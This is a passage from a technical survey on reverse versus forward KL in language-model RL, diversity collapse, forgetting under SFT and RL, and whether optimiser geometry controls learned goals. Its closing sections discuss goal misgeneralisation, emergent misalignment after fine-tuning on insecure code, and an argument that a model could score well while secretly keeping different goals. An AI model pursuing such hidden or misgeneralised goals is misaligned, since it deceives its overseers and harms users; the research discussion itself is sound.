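In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) use reverse KL for a different purpose, which is to train a model to match a teacher that is the same model with notes from an earlier attempt in its prompt. Averaged over three sets of test questions, Qwen3-8B scored 64.7% after this training and 58.2% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the same attempts. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to its training answers, while the reverse-KL method trains on answers the model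 generates without the notes. Because the data differ too, the comparison doesn't show that the direction of the KL caused the gain.

### The divergence that the code follows

Some experiments described as using reverse KL may actually push the model along the gradient of forward KL. GRPO usually estimates its penalty at each token from the ratio $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the token that the model sampled:

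$$u - \log u - 1.$$

Averaged over the current model's tokens, this equals reverse KL. But most implementations differentiate the formula for the sampled token and ignore how changing the model would change which tokens it samples. The gradient is then $(1 - u)\nabla\log\pi$. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the model's own tokens, what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-u\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

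where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. This is the gradient of forward KL on the next token, at points in the text that the current model reached. Both GX-Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues note that some GRPO implementations effectively use forward KL, citing work by Tang and Munos.

This affects how we should read the comparison by Deng and colleagues, because their reverse-KL baseline follows DeepSeek-R1's version of GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues list among these implementations. Their forward-KL formula has a similar problem. If the code differentiates it in the same way, it produces the gradient of half the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities, averaged over the reference model's tokens. The experiment therefore may not compare forward and reverse KL at all.

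### Whether reverse KL causes the loss of diversity

*Beyond Reverse KL* suggested in 2023 that reverse KL might explain why reinforcement learning made language models less varied, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still attributes the loss of variety to it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the reward and the strength of the KL penalty matter more than the direction of the KL. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, reverse KL makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Forward KL makes it about 200 times as likely, so the second answer almost disappears in both cases.

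When correct answers have equal rewards, both penalties preserve whatever imbalance the reference had. GX-Chen and colleagues propose to correct it by raising the rewards of rare correct answers. They choose a common correct answer $z$ as an anchor and give every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$R(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the three-answer example, raising the rarer correct answer's reward from 1 to 1.11 gives each correct answer a probability of 50% under reverse KL. The same rewards would overcorrect under forward KL, giving the common correct answer 24% and the rarer one 70%. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their approach works with both directions in practice, and they describe a second version that changes the reference probabilities as well as the rewards.

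But their analysis of the best policy can't explain every loss of diversity. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the best policy for a question must have an expected reward at least as high as the reference's. With right-or-wrong rewards, its pass@k must be at least as high too. If the trained model's pass@k falls below the reference's, either training hasn't reached the best policy for each question, or the improvement hasn't carried over to new questions.

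Training can also lose diversity without a KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simple model with several equally correct answers, GRPO without a penalty eventually moves all the probability onto one answer if the step size is small enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising expected reward, and lists KL constraints among the attempts to counter it.

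The geometry of the steps can contribute to the collapse. In the three-answer example without a penalty, suppose each answer has its own score, which a softmax converts into a probability. Under plain gradient ascent, a correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its probability, so the more common correct answer gains faster. With tiny steps, the ratio of the two correct answers grows from 3:1 to about 24:1 by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%. Natural gradient ascent raises both scores at the same rate and keeps the ratio at 3:1. A reverse-KL penalty would make 3:1 the only optimal ratio, but a small $\beta$ makes its pull on the policy weak.

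Some experiments confirm that a strong enough reverse-KL penalty can protect diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues found that GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$ preserved much more of the prover's coverage than GRPO without a penalty, and only three problems became unsolvable. They still attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, but say their experiments can't establish whether it changes the best solution available to a limited model or the course of training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy, and argues that it helps when the original model is capable but can hold back a weak one.

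In the DPH-RL mathematics results, the model trained with reverse KL scored 48.5%, while the one trained without a penalty scored 52.4%. This is the best evidence against reverse KL itself, because a penalty that was merely too weak shouldn't make the result worse than having none. But the effect isn't consistent across models. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, it scored 68.0% with reverse KL and 67.7% without a penalty. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO's usual KL term raised pass@16 on all six tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it on all six for a 30-billion-parameter one.

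## Which policy reinforcement learning reaches, and how much it forgets

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point, but reinforcement learning can keep it close without one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning damages a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. The claim resembles the nearest-fit theorem for mirror descent. Whether the claim holds depends partly on how the algorithm measures its steps.

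### Rejection sampling as a projection

The argument starts with rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a policy $p$ and keeping only the correct ones. If $S$ is the set of correct answers, the kept answers have the distribution $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

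The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore gives the perfect policy nearest to $p$ in reverse KL, which makes it a kind of projection.

In the previous section's example, the three answers have starting probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the last two are correct. Filtering gives $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$, whose divergence from the starting policy is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$. A policy that always gives the second answer is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.20.

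GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. With rewards of 0 and 1, Shenfeld and colleagues show that each update is a gradient step towards the filtered version of the current policy. They then analyse an idealised process that repeats two operations:

1. Filter the current policy to get a target $q_t$.
2. Among the policies the model can represent, choose the one that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$.

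Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process converges to the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. They assume a finite set of answers and an exponential family of policies that includes a perfect one. In an exponential family, log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Each fit must also be exact, or the errors across fits must have a finite sum. They acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent don't generally form such a family, so a real model may not reach the nearest policy exactly.

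### One reward, two limits

Without a penalty, natural gradient ascent keeps the two correct answers at 3:1 and plain gradient ascent doesn't, as the previous section noted. The following calculation, which isn't from *RL's Razor* or any other published source, shows why and finds where each method ends. As before, a softmax converts each answer's score $\theta_i$ into a probability $\pi_i$. The expected reward is $J = \pi_2 + \pi_3$, and its gradient is

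$$g_i = \pi_i (R_i - J).$$

Natural policy gradient multiplies this by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which for a softmax is $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. Multiplying $F$ by the list of rewards $R$ gives entries $\pi_i R_i - \pi_i J$, which is exactly $g$. The natural gradient is therefore $R$ itself, up to a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect the policy. The update is

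$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{\eta R(y)}.$$

This is exponentiated gradient descent applied to a reward, and in reinforcement learning it is a form of policy mirror descent. Each step multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so they keep their 3:1 ratio at any step size. With $\eta = 1$, the first step gives about $(0.36, 0.48, 0.16)$, and the limit is $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$, the nearest perfect policy.

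Plain gradient ascent behaves differently. Since $R_i - J = \pi_1$ for both correct answers, tiny steps give

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{dt} = \pi_1\pi_2, \qquad \frac{d\theta_3}{dt} = \pi_1\pi_3.$$

Each probability is $e^{\theta_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials. Multiplying the first equation by $e^{-\theta_2}$ and the second by $e^{-\theta_3}$ therefore makes both right-hand sides equal to $\pi_1/Z$. It follows that

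$$e^{-\theta_2} - e^{-\theta_3}$$

never changes during training. If the scores start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this quantity is $1/0.3 - 1/0.1 \approx -6.67$. So $e^{-\theta_3}$ always stays above 6.67, and $\theta_3$ can never rise above about −1.90. The three scores also keep the same sum, so the wrong answer's score can fall without limit only if $\theta_2$ rises without limit. The policy therefore tends to $(0, 1, 0)$, and the rarer correct answer disappears.

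This happens slowly compared with the loss of the wrong answer:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Ratio of correct answers, natural gradient | Ratio of correct answers, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3:1 | 8:1 |
| 1% | 3:1 | 24:1 |
| 0.1% | 3:1 | 74:1 |
| 0.01% | 3:1 | 232:1 |

With exact gradients, sign ascent, the idealised version of Adam, also keeps the 3:1 ratio here, because the gradient is positive for both correct answers. With sampled answers, the rarer one has a noisier gradient, so its score would rise more slowly on average.

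### What the proof leaves out

The drift under plain gradient ascent is consistent with the theorem, which describes a different procedure. An exact fit would move the policy from $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$ at once. Plain gradient ascent takes one step towards that target and then calculates a new target from the changed policy. The first gradient is $(-0.24, 0.18, 0.06)$, so the second answer's score rises three times as fast as the third's. As a result, the next target gives the second answer more than three times the probability of the third.

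The appendix of *RL's Razor* allows inexact fits if their errors have a finite sum. In this example, the error at each step is roughly the remaining probability of the wrong answer. Under plain gradient ascent, that probability eventually falls only in inverse proportion to training time, so the errors add up to infinity and the condition fails. Under natural policy gradient, the probability falls exponentially, so the condition holds.

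A finite total error isn't enough in general, however. Suppose one inexact fit changes the ratio from 3:1 to 5:1 and every later fit is exact. The total error is finite, but the process ends at 5:1 because each target depends on the current policy and nothing restores the original ratio. The appendix's assumptions also require every policy in the family to give every answer a positive probability and at least one policy to be perfect, which is impossible if any answer is wrong. Treating the perfect policy as a limit resolves this contradiction, but it doesn't fix the claim about errors.

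In the same example, the source of the data can matter more than the geometry. SFT on fixed demonstrations has a single best policy, which matches the proportions in the demonstrations, so natural and plain gradient descent both approach it.

| Training | Final policy | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.92 |
| Plain policy gradient | (0, 1, 0) | 1.20 |
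| SFT on filtered answers from the starting model | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.92 |
| SFT, correct answers split evenly | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.06 |
| SFT, only the third answer | (0, 0, 1) | 2.30 |

Changing the geometry of policy gradient raises the divergence from the starting policy by about 0.29, while changing the demonstrations used for SFT can raise it by 1.39. But on-policy training doesn't always end closer to the starting policy than SFT does. Plain policy gradient ends further away than SFT on demonstrations split evenly among the correct answers.

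### Tests on Qwen and a robot

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, with wrong answers removed. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code.

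They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of the old performance, especially after training on mathematics. For the chemistry task, they repeated the SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

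The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot controlled by OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and instructions into movements. Researchers trained the model to pick up a can and then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved this skill better than supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from another robot policy.

### Which distance predicts forgetting

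To find out what controls forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues designed ParityMNIST, a task small enough that networks can be trained on it hundreds of times. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit label of the same parity counts as correct. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies achieve perfect accuracy.

They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these digit images, with random labels of the correct parity, and on 500 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. One version of SFT used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. GRPO rewarded any label with the correct parity.

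For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change from the starting model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
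| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weight change, $\ell_1$ norm | 0.34 |

The runs for different methods and labellings fell on almost the same curve when plotted against forward KL. The fit was weaker in the language-model experiments ($R^2 = 0.71$). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

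The Fisher-weighted distance may have failed because fine-tuning can move a model too far for the Fisher matrix to approximate KL, even though the researchers calculated the matrix on inputs from the old task.

The theorem uses reverse KL, but the best predictor of forgetting is forward KL. Replacing one with the other in the theorem wouldn't work, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite for every perfect policy $\pi$ if the starting policy $\pi_0$ ever gives a wrong answer. But in the three-answer example, if the wrong answer keeps a tiny fixed probability, forward KL is also lowest when the correct answers keep their 3:1 ratio. The theorem gives some reason to expect low forward KL as well, but it doesn't explain why forward KL predicts forgetting better, or why KL on digits should affect performance on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for this connection.

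Their strongest evidence comes from changing the labels for SFT. They calculated an "oracle" labelling, which is the perfect policy closest to the starting network and keeps that network's relative preferences among the correct labels. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. So on ParityMNIST, SFT could avoid most forgetting if its labels suited the network, even though they weren't on-policy.

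### When the KL law fails

In *Retaining by Doing*, Howard Chen and colleagues found a weaker connection between KL and forgetting in language models. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between forward KL and the loss of other abilities was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for only 27% of the variation.

Reinforcement learning still had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but among versions of SFT, a smaller KL didn't reliably mean less forgetting. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, SFT on answers from a larger model gave a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 percentage points on other tasks. SFT on the model's own correct answers gave a KL of 3.0 but a loss of 14.0 points. Each KL estimate used 100 examples, so sampling noise may explain some of the mismatch.

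*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct conflict. Its reinforcement-learning model retained earlier tasks better than the SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence in its outputs. SFT had reorganised the model's internal circuits more than reinforcement learning had.

One explanation is that these KL measurements use the wrong data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that forgetting on an old task has an upper limit that depends on forward KL on that task:

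$$|\text{change in expected reward}| \ \le\ B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})}.$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and the bar denotes an average per token over text generated by the old policy on the old task. KL on the new task is a usable proxy for this average only if the two tasks are similar enough. The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 percentage points requires an average KL of at most 0.000005 per token.

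Luo and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Models trained with reinforcement learning severely forgot earlier tasks, and GRPO's usual KL penalty made them worse at learning new tasks and did not reduce the forgetting. They argue that some earlier tests used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which may have been partly familiar from pretraining and so easier to retain.

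### One peak or two

Howard Chen and colleagues study how the shape of the policy affects forgetting. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", which suggests that reverse KL should forget more. The researchers tested this with bell curves. In the target distribution, one peak held 75% of the probability and represented old knowledge, and another represented the new task.

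In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9 (1 is full overlap), its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, which agrees with the textbook description.

In the second simulation, the model started with two bell curves, one near the old peak and one between the peaks. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12 for the same gain. When the second curve started further from the new peak, reverse KL began to cause forgetting as well.

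The second simulation is probably closer to a language model, which can answer one type of question differently without changing all its other answers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The samples for forward KL came only from the new peak, so a model that fitted them perfectly would put no probability on the old one. The samples for reverse KL came from the model itself, including its old peak.

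### Nearly on-policy data

Howard Chen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU and arithmetic puzzles. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points on the test but lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

GRPO's KL penalty didn't cause most of this difference. Training with a penalty weight of 0.05 and training with no penalty gave similar trade-offs, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE is an older policy gradient method that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same question. It often learned less than GRPO, but it usually forgot roughly as little.

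To test the source of the data directly, they varied how recently the model had written the answers used for SFT:

- **Once, before training.** The starting model answered each question five times, and SFT used the correct answers. The model still forgot severely.
- **At the start of each epoch.** The current model wrote new answers before every pass through the questions. Training reached accuracy similar to or higher than ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.
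- **During a reinforcement-learning run.** SFT used the answers that GRPO had produced along the way. It learned slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more.

SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model before training can still move the model far from its start, which is a problem for the simple projection argument. These answers are samples from the filtered distribution, which is the nearest perfect policy, so SFT on them should end as close to the start as a perfect policy can. It does so in the three-answer example. But when Howard Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B this way on MMLU, its KL from the start was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks.

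A likely reason is that five answers are a tiny sample of the ways to answer a question. SFT can keep making those exact wordings more probable, even though the full filtered distribution contains many others. Using new answers at each epoch would limit this, because the model would no longer train repeatedly on the same small set. The size of the updates may also matter. A learning rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting in their experiments, but the model then learned less, even with more epochs.

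### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that poor settings caused much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. They reran four of the experiments from *Retaining by Doing*, using the learning rates in its released code, and then tried SFT with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Smaller batches give more updates per epoch, which helps a model learn with small steps. The table gives changes in percentage points on the new task and, after the slash, on other tasks:

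| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The new settings removed most of the forgetting in every case, without changing the demonstrations. GRPO still caused less forgetting in both tests of the smaller model. The comparison favours SFT somewhat, because Joshi and colleagues changed the settings for SFT but ran GRPO with only one configuration per experiment.

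Tuning is a less complete explanation for the results in *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings for both methods. Its SFT runs included learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batches of 16. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT with similar settings on the same chemistry dataset preserved earlier abilities well, but they used a larger Qwen model and different benchmarks. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper by Shenfeld and others, and couldn't identify the cause.

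That later paper introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which is useful here because it combines on-policy data with forward KL. The model generates an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model acts as its teacher. The teacher's prompt also includes a correct demonstration. At every token of the model's answer, training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{model})$. The paper described the objective as reverse KL, but its authors later told Joshi and colleagues that they had used forward KL.

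Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT on Qwen 2.5 7B, choosing each method's settings by the sum of its performance on new and old tasks. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old ones, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On legal questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. SDFT also avoided severe forgetting across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't always necessary, and its benefit doesn't require reverse KL.

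At the highest learning rate, performance fell by 20–49 points on tests where the model had to write an answer, but by only 3–8 points on multiple-choice tests. Some of what was measured as forgetting may therefore be trouble producing a usable answer, even though the model still has the knowledge.

Demonstrations that resemble the model's own answers may also reduce forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, to train two students, a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more widely. The paper attributes this to a poorer match between teacher and student, although the two students also differed in other ways.

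The main comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning on language models, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, used AdamW for both methods. They therefore don't test the role of optimiser geometry, and a different preconditioning rule can't explain why one method forgot less. Geometry could still affect how much either method forgets, as the earlier experiment with Shampoo suggests. Testing this would require reinforcement-learning runs that use different optimisers but reach the same reward.

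### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

Reinforcement learning usually changes a language model's weights less than SFT does, but researchers disagree about what this means. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 70% of weights kept their original values. Training only the weights that had changed produced nearly the same model as training all of them. The changes were still close to full rank, so they affected many directions in each weight matrix.

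Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, which keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. For weights near 0.02, stored values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a total change smaller than 0.00006. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise format, performance was the same but the updates were no longer sparse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also describes the changes as small and widespread. In its reinforcement-learning runs, no weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights.

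The visible changes tend to occur in the same places, which rounding doesn't explain. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the entries that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes tended to avoid "principal weights", the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. SFT changed the leading singular directions much more than reinforcement learning did.

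Zhu and colleagues explain this with a limit on how far each update moves the policy. If a small step $\Delta$ changes the policy by a KL of at most $K$, the quadratic approximation gives

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F \Delta \le K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $F$ in the directions of the update. They argue that the structure of the pretrained model then steers these small updates away from its principal directions. But the inequality also holds for small SFT steps, and it gives almost no limit in directions where $\mu$ is close to zero, which are common in overparameterised models. It can't by itself explain the difference from SFT.

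To test the role of the model's structure, they rotated some weight matrices in a way that left the network's function unchanged. After training, the entries that changed in those layers overlapped with those that changed in the original run no more than expected by chance. This shows that the location of the updates depends on the parameterisation, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. A rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so even plain gradient descent, whose updates would rotate along with the weights, would change different entries.

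Which weights are trained may not matter much for learning the task. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained only a random 1% of the weights and matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on three models and two types of task. Different random selections all worked, even though they had almost no weights in common.

Small weight changes also don't guarantee that a model will keep its abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found larger weight changes under SFT than under RL in every layer and suggested that these overwrite what the model learned earlier. But on ParityMNIST, some networks forgot after small weight changes, while others changed a lot without forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also measured weight changes in three norms and found no clear difference between the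 runs that forgot severely and those that didn't.

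## Can training geometry control what objective a model learns?

Optimisers can change which cue an image classifier relies on, and penalties can change which correct answers a language model keeps. Developers might therefore hope to use one or the other to control the goal that a model learns to pursue. The case Pascanu and colleagues make for choosing optimisers by their solutions encourages this hope, although their own examples concern forgetting and sparsity. For the idea to work, four things have to be true:

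1. Several objectives fit the same training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
2. The geometry of training selects among them in a way that developers can predict.
3. Developers can express the property they want as a norm, a potential or a divergence.
4. The selection survives in large models and through further training.

### One reward, several goals

There is good evidence that training data can be consistent with more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. They distinguish the two formally by comparing how well two models explain the agent's actions, one in which it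 pursues some reward and one in which it has no goal. If the agent earns little of the training reward but the first model explains its actions better, it has misgeneralised its goal.

Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going to the end had required the same behaviour throughout training, so both had earned the same reward.

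The "goal" here is a description of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues note that other descriptions could fit, such as "head for a tall wall", though further tests supported "move right".

In a second experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape should matter. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which is why geometry might offer some control over what objective a model learns.

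But changing the data also worked. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

### What a small norm selects

The one-point example can serve as a miniature CoinRun. Let the first feature represent the coin, with strength 1, and the second the end of the level, with strength 2. In training they always occur together, and the model should give that place a score of 1. The perfect fits again satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. If the coin later moves, the coin's new position scores $w_1$ and the end of the level scores $2w_2$. An agent that heads for the higher score then behaves as follows:

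| Geometry, starting from zero | Score of the coin | Score of the level's end | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.20 | 0.80 | End |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm | 0.33 | 0.67 | End |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 0.00 | 1.00 | End |
| Metric with 1 and 16 on the diagonal | 0.80 | 0.20 | Coin |

The selection is perfectly predictable, but all three standard norms select the stronger feature, so the solution that relies only on the coin, $(1, 0)$, is not the smallest perfect fit in any of them. If the coin's feature had strength 2 and the other had strength 1, the agent would go to the coin under the same norms.

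The metric in the last row gets the agent to the coin by heavily penalising changes to the second weight. A designer has to know which weight represents the unwanted cue to choose this metric, and with that knowledge could instead add a training example in which the coin appears alone. Then $(1, 0)$ is the only perfect fit, and every geometry in the table leads to it.

The weights that respond to a cue are much harder to find in a trained network, and whether an optimiser increases or reduces reliance on the cue can depend on the cue's strength. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, networks trained with SGD relied less on the misleading pixel than those trained with Muon when the pixel was faint, but not when it was bright.

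In one case from research on emergent misalignment, the smaller change to the weights is also the worse one. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write code with hidden security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect when they trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

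One explanation, by Soligo and colleagues, is that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become generally misaligned than to misbehave only in the trained domain. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding and adds that the general solution was also more stable. If this explanation is right, an optimiser that keeps the weight change small, as measured by the same norm, would favour general misalignment, the outcome developers most want to avoid.

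In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that avoided the broad solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one was better aligned than the other despite a lower training loss. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests it was mostly noise.

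This is only indirect evidence about geometry, because a schedule changes the size of the steps rather than how the optimiser measures them. In most of the study's experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so here too optimisers need to be compared at the same training loss.

### Do steepest paths favour proxies?

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, Ruthenis (2022) argues that gradient-based training favours proxies, meaning goals that only correlate with the intended one. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the order in which a network learns concepts. A concept such as "what the user meant" builds on simpler ones, so the network can't represent it early in training. But each gradient step is chosen to lower the current loss, so early steps connect behaviour to simpler features that happen to accompany reward.

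Once these proxies work well, little loss remains for the intended concept to reduce. Researchers call this gradient starvation. With the logistic loss, an example with score $s$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^s)$. If a proxy has raised every score from 0 to 5, the gradient towards any new feature is about 75 times smaller. By then the network may represent the intended concept, but training does little to connect it to behaviour.

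Ruthenis extends the argument to models that can plan. By the time planning appears, the proxies already guide behaviour and carry useful skills. Improving the planner then lowers the loss more than correcting its target does. A model that understood its own training could eventually score well by working out what its trainers wanted, while keeping different goals. This later part is more speculative because it assumes, for instance, that general intelligence appears abruptly, which Ruthenis presents only as plausible.

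The part about proxies has some experimental support. Gradient descent learns strong features first in simple networks. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

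Gradient starvation affects examples that the proxy already gets right. An example that the proxy gets badly wrong still has a large gradient, and in CoinRun a small share of such examples was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Starvation should therefore matter most for proxies that almost never fail in training.

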